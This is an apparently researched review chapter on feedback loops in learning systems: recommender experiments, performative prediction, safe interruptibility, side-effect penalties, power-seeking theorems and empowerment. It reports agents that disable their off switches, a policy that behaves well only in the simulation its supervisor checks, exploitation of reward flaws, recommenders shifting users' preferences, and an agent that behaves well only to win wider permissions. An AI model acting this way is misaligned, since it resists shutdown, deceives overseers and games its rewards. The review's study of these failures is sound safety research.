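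Pinterest measures the value of new content by comparing successful visits between two groups of users. One group sees only content from before the experiment began. The other also sees new content but loses an equal amount of content at random, so both groups' catalogues are the same size. In North America, the difference between the groups was 24 percent larger in 2025 than in 2024, and the number of successful content providers across the platform rose by 99 percent. Some of this growth could be due to changes in what people uploaded. Randomised comparisons between users with and without the improvements provide stronger evidence, and they found that engagement with under-explored content was 13 percent higher in search, 27 percent higher in related images and 37 percent higher in the home feed.

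Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *From Waste to Discovery* that simply promoting unfamiliar items often backfires in practice. Their system for the Chinese shopping platform Taobao instead gives another chance to items that scored highly but never appeared in a feed. In randomised tests, it raised the number of categories users discovered by 3.47 percent and completed video views by 2.62 percent. These results do not measure whether the pool of successful items grew.

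### The cost of splitting the catalogue

An experiment that splits the catalogue shrinks the recommender's choice set. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Snap by comparing groups that used the same recommender. Each group contained 10 percent of viewers, but viewers in the first could see new and under-explored posts from 70 percent of creators, and viewers in the second from only 10 percent. The second group spent 12.3 percent less time on such posts and completed 19 percent fewer of them. A group with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators spent 29.8 percent less time on them. The losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

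A recommender looks for the best match for each viewer, and the best match in a small catalogue is usually worse. If match quality has an upper limit, the loss disappears as the platform grows, because even a small share of a huge catalogue contains some near-perfect matches. If a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss remains at about

1 − p^(1/α)

however large the platform is. Here p is the share of the catalogue that remains, and α is lower when exceptional matches are more common. Shen and colleagues fitted α = 14.9 to the loss of viewing time in the 10 percent group. With that value, the formula predicts a loss of 21.3 percent for the 2 percent group, well below the actual 29.8 percent. It did better in a separate test that hid 10 percent of the whole catalogue from each viewer. Viewing time fell by 1.18 percent, give or take 0.71 points, and the formula had predicted 0.71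 percent.

In a real experiment, both groups have the smaller catalogue, so much of the loss cancels out when the platform compares them. But the platform is then testing a poorer service than the one it will launch. Su and colleagues argue that a test is representative of a full launch if it divides users and videos in equal proportions. This preserves the number of views per video, but each viewer still has fewer videos to choose from. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5 percent, Snap would need 47 percent of viewers and creators in each group, so it could run only one such experiment at a time.

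The split may also affect how much creators post. Compared with creators in a group with a larger audience, those in the 10 percent group posted 2.4 percent less and those in the 2 percent group posted 3.6 percent less.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

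They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss ℓ on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. Instead of searching for this model, developers usually retrain, finding the best model for the data that the previous one produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

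Suppose a video service forecasts the probability θ that a user will watch a cooking video, and shows it more prominently when the forecast is higher. The user watches it with probability p = 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the first forecast is 0, the user watches 30 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.3. Later forecasts are 0.45, 0.525, and so on, approaching 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 produces a probability of 0.6, so it is stable.

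The expected squared error is (p − θ)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures how far the forecast θ is from the true probability p, and the second measures how unpredictable the user is.

| Forecast | Probability of watching | Error from a wrong probability | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 1 has the lowest total error, even though it is 20 percentage points too high, because it makes the user more predictable. An evaluator who saw only the total error would prefer this forecast, but the user might not want so many cooking videos.

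### When retraining converges

Retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. They measure the movement of the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and smooth with constant β, retraining converges whenever

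ε < γ/β.

Roughly, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the cooking example, both are 2, so ε must be below 1. Here ε is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the distance to 0.6.

A stronger response to the forecast can prevent convergence. Suppose an app forecasts a jam with probability θ, and enough drivers avoid the road that the actual probability is 1 − θ. A forecast of 0.2 leads to jams 80 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.8, which leads to jams 20 percent of the time, and the forecasts keep alternating. Moving only halfway to each new estimate would bring the forecast to 0.5, where it would stay. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related method that uses regularisation to prevent large jumps between models.

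When predictions have little influence, stable and optimal models are close together. If the probability of watching were 0.3 + 0.1θ, the stable forecast would be 0.333 and the optimal one about 0.313. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that stable models can be far from optimal (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021). If the probability is instead 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining converges to 0.5, where the error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an error of 0.20. The squared error on any fixed set of data is convex, with a single lowest point, but here the performative risk peaks at 0.5. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which the performative risk is also convex, and give methods for minimising it directly.

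Later work extends the convergence results to more kinds of learner. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits networks where different parameters can give the same predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time converges to stability. This regret compares the algorithm with a fixed alternative on the data that the algorithm's own predictions produced. In the cooking example, a fixed forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.40 on the data produced under the stable forecast of 0.6, so it looks much worse than the stable forecast, but its error would be 0.20 if the service used it.

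Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model always has the same effect, whatever models came before it, which poorly describes a platform whose creators have already left. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) study systems that make a series of decisions, where the policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They prove that repeated retraining with a regularised objective converges to a stable policy under certain conditions.

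### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

Ordinary retraining does not reach the forecast of 1, because each round takes the latest data as given. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how other training methods can reward a learner for changing its own data. Suppose a developer runs five versions of the cooking forecast, fixed at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with its own users. Their errors are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. If the developer keeps the version with the lowest error, it will be the forecast of 1, which influences its users most, although nobody intended this.

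Krueger and colleagues found that methods with an outer loop of selection sometimes exploited such influence in simple tests, as did Q-learning. To counter this, they swapped the learners' environments during training. In the example, the developer could randomly reassign users after each forecast had taken effect but before scoring the versions. Each version would then be scored on users who watch 60 percent of the time on average. The forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.40 and the forecast of 0.6 an error of 0.24, so the developer would keep the version that forecast 0.6.

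Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested another remedy on simulated users. They predicted how a recommender would change users' preferences and penalised it for moving those preferences outside a range considered safe. The recommender could still generate engagement without manipulating its users. On a real platform, developers would have to decide which preference changes are acceptable and estimate how preferences change from behaviour that the recommender had already influenced.

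## Interrupting a learning agent or changing its options

A supervisor can stop a learning agent when it does something harmful, or take away some of its options. The agent's data then includes the results of the intervention, and the agent may learn something from them that nobody intended.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1.0 an hour for carrying boxes in from the yard and 0.7 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a worker then switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for that hour. Yard work therefore averages 0.5 an hour. A robot that learns from this average comes to prefer sorting, although its owner chose the rewards to get boxes out of the yard. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar robot, with a reward of 0.6 for sorting. Once the robot stays indoors, it also stops getting data about the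 yard, as in the hot stove effect, so it would not find out if the interruptions ended.

If the robot can reach its own off switch, it can earn more reward by disabling the switch than by sorting. Suppose disabling the switch takes one hour, during which the robot earns nothing. It then earns N − 1 over N hours, against 0.7N for sorting, so disabling the switch is better if at least four hours remain. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent discovered a plan of this kind by trial and error. It left the square where it earned its rewards, disabled the button and came back, for a total reward just below the theoretical maximum. The proposed remedy is to feed the agent simulated observations during an interruption, so that its data record it as still on the square.

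The robot cannot choose what to do while it is off, and its earlier actions affect how often a person switches it off. A person can interrupt it if it goes into the yard, but not if it has disabled the switch. Its choice set is therefore endogenous, even though a person interrupts it.

### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. After history h, the agent takes action a with probability

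θI(h) × π′(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a | h).

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π′ is the policy that the supervisor imposes, such as standing still. I(h) and θ are part of the agent. Their product is the probability that the agent switches to π′ once someone has pressed the stop button, not how often anyone presses it. I(h) depends on the history, and θ sets an upper limit on the probability.

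An agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π′, its own policy can become as good as the best policy for a future without interruptions, while θ rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies in the situations the interrupted agent reaches. This measure leaves out the harm from mistakes already made, as does the regret that stops growing once an agent is in Hell.

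Some standard algorithms have this property. Suppose the robot first chooses where to work, and in the yard it can either carry boxes, worth 1, or stand still, worth 0. An interruption makes it stand still. Q-learning moves its estimate for going into the yard towards the value of the best action there. That value is 1 whatever the robot actually did, so the robot still prefers the yard to sorting. Sarsa, another common algorithm, moves its estimate towards

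r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually took next. Half the time the robot stood still, so the estimate settles at 0.5 (leaving out the discount), and the robot learns to sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change. In their Safe Sarsa, a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor made it do something else.

The result depends on how the designer records the interruption. If the data showed rain as an outside event that sometimes ends the hour without a reward, Q-learning would also arrive at 0.5.

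Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently capable agent must learn to resist interruption. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction.

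### Practice between interruptions

Q-learning can ignore interruptions only if it gets enough uninterrupted practice. The warehouse robot gets this practice in dry hours, but if the worker switched it off every time it entered the yard, it would never carry a box or learn the value of doing so.

The proof therefore requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its policy gradually stops exploring. To guarantee this, Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail. For example, on the n-th visit to a state, the agent could explore with probability 1/√n, and an interruption could fail with the same probability. At the hundredth visit, each probability is 10 percent, so the agent has at least a 1 percent chance of exploring without interruption. In general this chance is at least 1/n, and its sum over all visits grows without limit, so the agent never stops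 trying any action. If interruptions failed with probability 1/n instead, the sum could be only about 2.6, and the agent might try some actions just a few times.

The button sometimes fails, which is a real drawback. Under another schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, interruptions could still fail 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A designer can make failures a hundred times rarer, but the agent then gets less practice and learns more slowly. The theorem also assumes a finite, communicating MDP, so it does not apply where a mistake can trap the agent.

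### Agents that adapt to interruptions

Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its estimates assume that the agent will carry out its own choices. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not predict the behaviour. Safe Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

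In one of their tests, an agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and can either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work pays 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw pays 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. One time in ten, the environment swaps the agent's choice of setting. The expected rewards below follow from these rules:

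| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies, which adjust a whole policy according to its total reward, found a policy that behaves well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's result is preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

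Ignoring modified actions can also be harmful. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions then became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, though they did not disable their off switches. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled their off switches. A designer could get the right behaviour in both cases by recording an interruption as a modified action and drunkenness as part of the environment.

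Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, are easy to make safely interruptible. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for training language models, is one of these methods, so the theorem about Q-learning does not cover models trained with GRPO.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that expects interruptions and plans for the reward it will actually receive. Orseau and Armstrong prove that such an agent is not safely interruptible in general. For example, a warehouse robot that correctly predicted interruptions due to rain would still stay indoors.

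Sometimes people want the agent to plan for being interrupted. If they switch the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down its box first. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Planning ahead also matters when supervisors extend an agent's permissions gradually. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is authorised to do, and treats future authorisation as an incentive for good behaviour now. For example, a company might let a software agent edit a database only after it completes 20 tasks without an error. The agent's past actions then determine whether editing enters its choice set. But an agent that would benefit from access has a reason to behave well for 20 tasks whatever it plans to do on the twenty-first, so a clean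 record is weaker evidence of its later behaviour than it appears to be.

### Handing back control

Interruptions can also affect an agent that has finished training. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone that had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. The drone could see only the nearest few aircraft, and its destination only some of the time, so it relied on a network with a memory. During an override, another controller steered, but the drone's memory kept updating.

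Conrad and colleagues compared flights with and without an override under the same conditions. With an ordinary network, 23 percent of overrides caused the failure of a mission that would otherwise have succeeded. They excluded collisions during and just after the override, so this figure reflects what the drone did once it was back in control. The failures came partly from the drone's position and partly from its memory. When they copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, collisions became more likely even though the drone was in the same place.

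Erasing the network's memory at the handover made collisions more frequent, since it also removed useful information. Telling the network when an override was happening worked better, and the best design of this kind cut the failures caused by overrides by 69 percent. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns in the long run, so an agent could meet that standard and still crash ten seconds after a handover.

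### Penalties for closing off options

A designer can also penalise an agent for closing off options, so that people need to interrupt it less often. The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent could still return to some reference state. This penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so further damage adds nothing to it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this flaw magnitude insensitivity. Relative reachability avoids it by adding up the agent's loss of access across all states.

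Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent some auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. The agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ, for each one, which measures how well it could pursue that goal if it tried. If ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

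where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be permanently stuck, reduces one value to 4 and the other to 9. The changes add up to 7, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/20, or 0.23. Walking round the crate changes one value by 1, so the penalty is 0.03.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in small grid worlds. This works because different goals often depend on the same things, so damage that matters to people usually affects some random goals too. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), an agent with a single random auxiliary goal completed its task in much larger environments and avoided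 many side effects.

The choice of comparison can create bad incentives. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it. If the penalty compares the world with what it would have been had the robot never acted, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. AUP avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

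AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid a shutdown becomes better able to pursue its goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But the penalty also applies to useful gains. An agent that saved a new tool would be penalised for every auxiliary goal that the tool made easier.

The version of AUP that learned without a model of its environment failed the shutdown test, one of five grid-world tests. The agent had two steps to disable its off switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with γ = 0.996. If it disables the switch now, this goal is worth 250. If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a change of 1, when the real change is 250. A version that plans ahead can correct this by comparing what would happen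 if the agent did nothing for several steps.

The same flaw can hide other delayed harm. A robot that turns on a bath tap barely changes what it could do next, since it could turn the tap off again. If it then does nothing, it never receives a penalty, even while the bathroom floods.

A strong penalty can also stop the agent from completing its task. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. When λ was above 1, the penalty for reaching the goal was larger than the reward, so the agent never reached it.

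### Why optimal policies often keep options open

An agent may preserve its options even when it is neither rewarded nor penalized for doing so. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which preserving options is the best policy for most reward functions.

Suppose a robot can either shut down, which is one final state, or continue and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. A robot that cares only about where it ends up should therefore continue in the other 18.

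The general theorem compares two actions by the long-run outcomes available after each, where an outcome is a pattern of states that the agent can maintain indefinitely. If the outcomes available after the first action include a copy of all those available after the second, then the first is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. The theorem assumes a finite MDP with the required symmetry and an agent that follows an optimal policy and gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

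Unlike Fisher and Hanemann's planner, these agents do not keep options open to wait for information, because they have nothing left to learn. Each agent has a known best outcome and may give up all the others when it reaches that one. The larger set contains an agent's best outcome more often.

The count also depends on what the agent can do before it stops. If the robot could choose among ten parking places before shutting down, and each counted as a separate outcome, it should continue under only 3 in 13 assignments. According to the theorem, the action that leads to more outcomes is optimal under more assignments, and that action may be shutting down.

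Critics mainly object that developers do not pick reward functions at random, so a result about most rearrangements does not give the probability that a particular system will avoid shutdown, and that trained networks are not optimal policies. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward shapes a network during training but does not necessarily become its goal. That same year, he and Tadepalli extended the theorem to many decision rules that are not optimal, if changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

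In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to favour options that leave them more choices later. He considers this weak support at best for predictions of catastrophe. The theorem does make it less surprising that two of the four algorithms Langlois and Everitt tested learned to disable an off switch, since an agent that cannot move can reach few outcomes.

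### Influence in both directions

Counting outcomes measures what an agent could bring about, but not how much others can influence it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to measure both.

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, so an accurate report of the toss shares 1 bit with it. Mutual information has no direction. James Massey's directed information, introduced in 1990, adds one by following two sequences through time:

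I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the X values so far help to predict the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y values already reveal.

Empowerment is the directed information from an agent's actions to its observations, maximised over policies. Plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, maximised over a chosen set of environments. Abel and colleagues extend both measures to any interval of actions and any interval of observations. For a particular agent in a particular environment, there is nothing to maximise over, so the measures give the influence that actually occurs.

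Suppose Alice and Bob play poker, and each observes the other's bets. Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her empowerment equals his plasticity, and his empowerment equals her plasticity. Her choice set is endogenous because her past bets determine how many chips she has left. With seven chips, she can bet anything from 0 to 7, so one bet can convey at most 3 bits. With one chip, it can convey at most 1 bit. She may convey less than these limits allow, and if she always bets the same amount, her bets convey nothing.

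*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the policy achieving maximum empowerment is only a way to score a situation and does not predict what anyone will do.

Abel and colleagues also describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. The lever has more effect in each room to the right, until in the last one the mouse has full control. In a simplified version, the mouse chooses "on" or "off" at random at each step, and the light either obeys or follows the coin:

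| How often the lever works | Light matches the mouse's choice | Bits from the mouse | Bits from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Always | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The bits from the coin are new information that could influence the mouse's later actions. If the coin gradually becomes biased, a mouse that stays in the last room will never find out.

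### The limit on the sum

Abel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of influence share a budget. Take any interval of k actions and any interval of l observations. Empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus plasticity from the same observations to the same actions, is at most

min(k log₂|A|, l log₂|O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The printed theorem counts one step too few in each interval and swaps |A| and |O|.) Over ten steps with two actions and two observations, the limit is 10 bits. If the mouse's choices account for 7 bits of what the light does, the light can account for at most 3 bits of what the mouse does.

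The limit applies separately to each pair of intervals, so an agent can ease the tradeoff by alternating between watching and acting. The mouse could spend ten steps in the leftmost room responding to the light, and then ten in the last room controlling it. Each phase has its own limit of 10 bits, and the mouse can use almost all 10 for plasticity in the first phase and all 10 for empowerment in the second. The total over 20 steps is still at most 20 bits, but the mouse can learn without permanently giving up control.

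The limit is a poor guide to how well an agent can control anything in practice. Abel and colleagues find that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because nothing there could have turned out differently. By symmetry, a particular agent that acts deterministically has zero empowerment. A boat's autopilot that calculates each correction from its satellite fixes therefore has zero empowerment, because anyone who knew the fixes could predict the corrections. Yet it can respond to its observations and still hold its course through a storm.

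Neither plasticity nor empowerment distinguishes useful information from noise. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, gave a simulated agent a choice between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random square. An agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room, where it had the most unpredictable events to react to and no control over them. Maximising empowerment can go wrong in a similar way. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent that chooses to control an irrelevant distraction and learns nothing about the quantity that matters.

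An agent can have high plasticity without learning. A thermostat that switches on whenever the room is cold has high plasticity if the temperature is unpredictable, but it never changes its rule. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the agent's parameters change.

An off switch uses very little of the budget. If a supervisor stops an agent at random on 1 percent of its steps, the signal carries about 0.08 bits per step. An agent that reads and writes one of 50,000 tokens at each step has a budget of 15.6 bits per step. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to prevent people from interrupting such an agent.

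Safe interruptibility requires the interruption signal to change what the agent does now without changing the policy it learns. Plasticity as defined here measures only how observations affect the agent's actions. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect the agent's choice of policy, which could help an evaluator detect whether an agent is learning from its interruptions.
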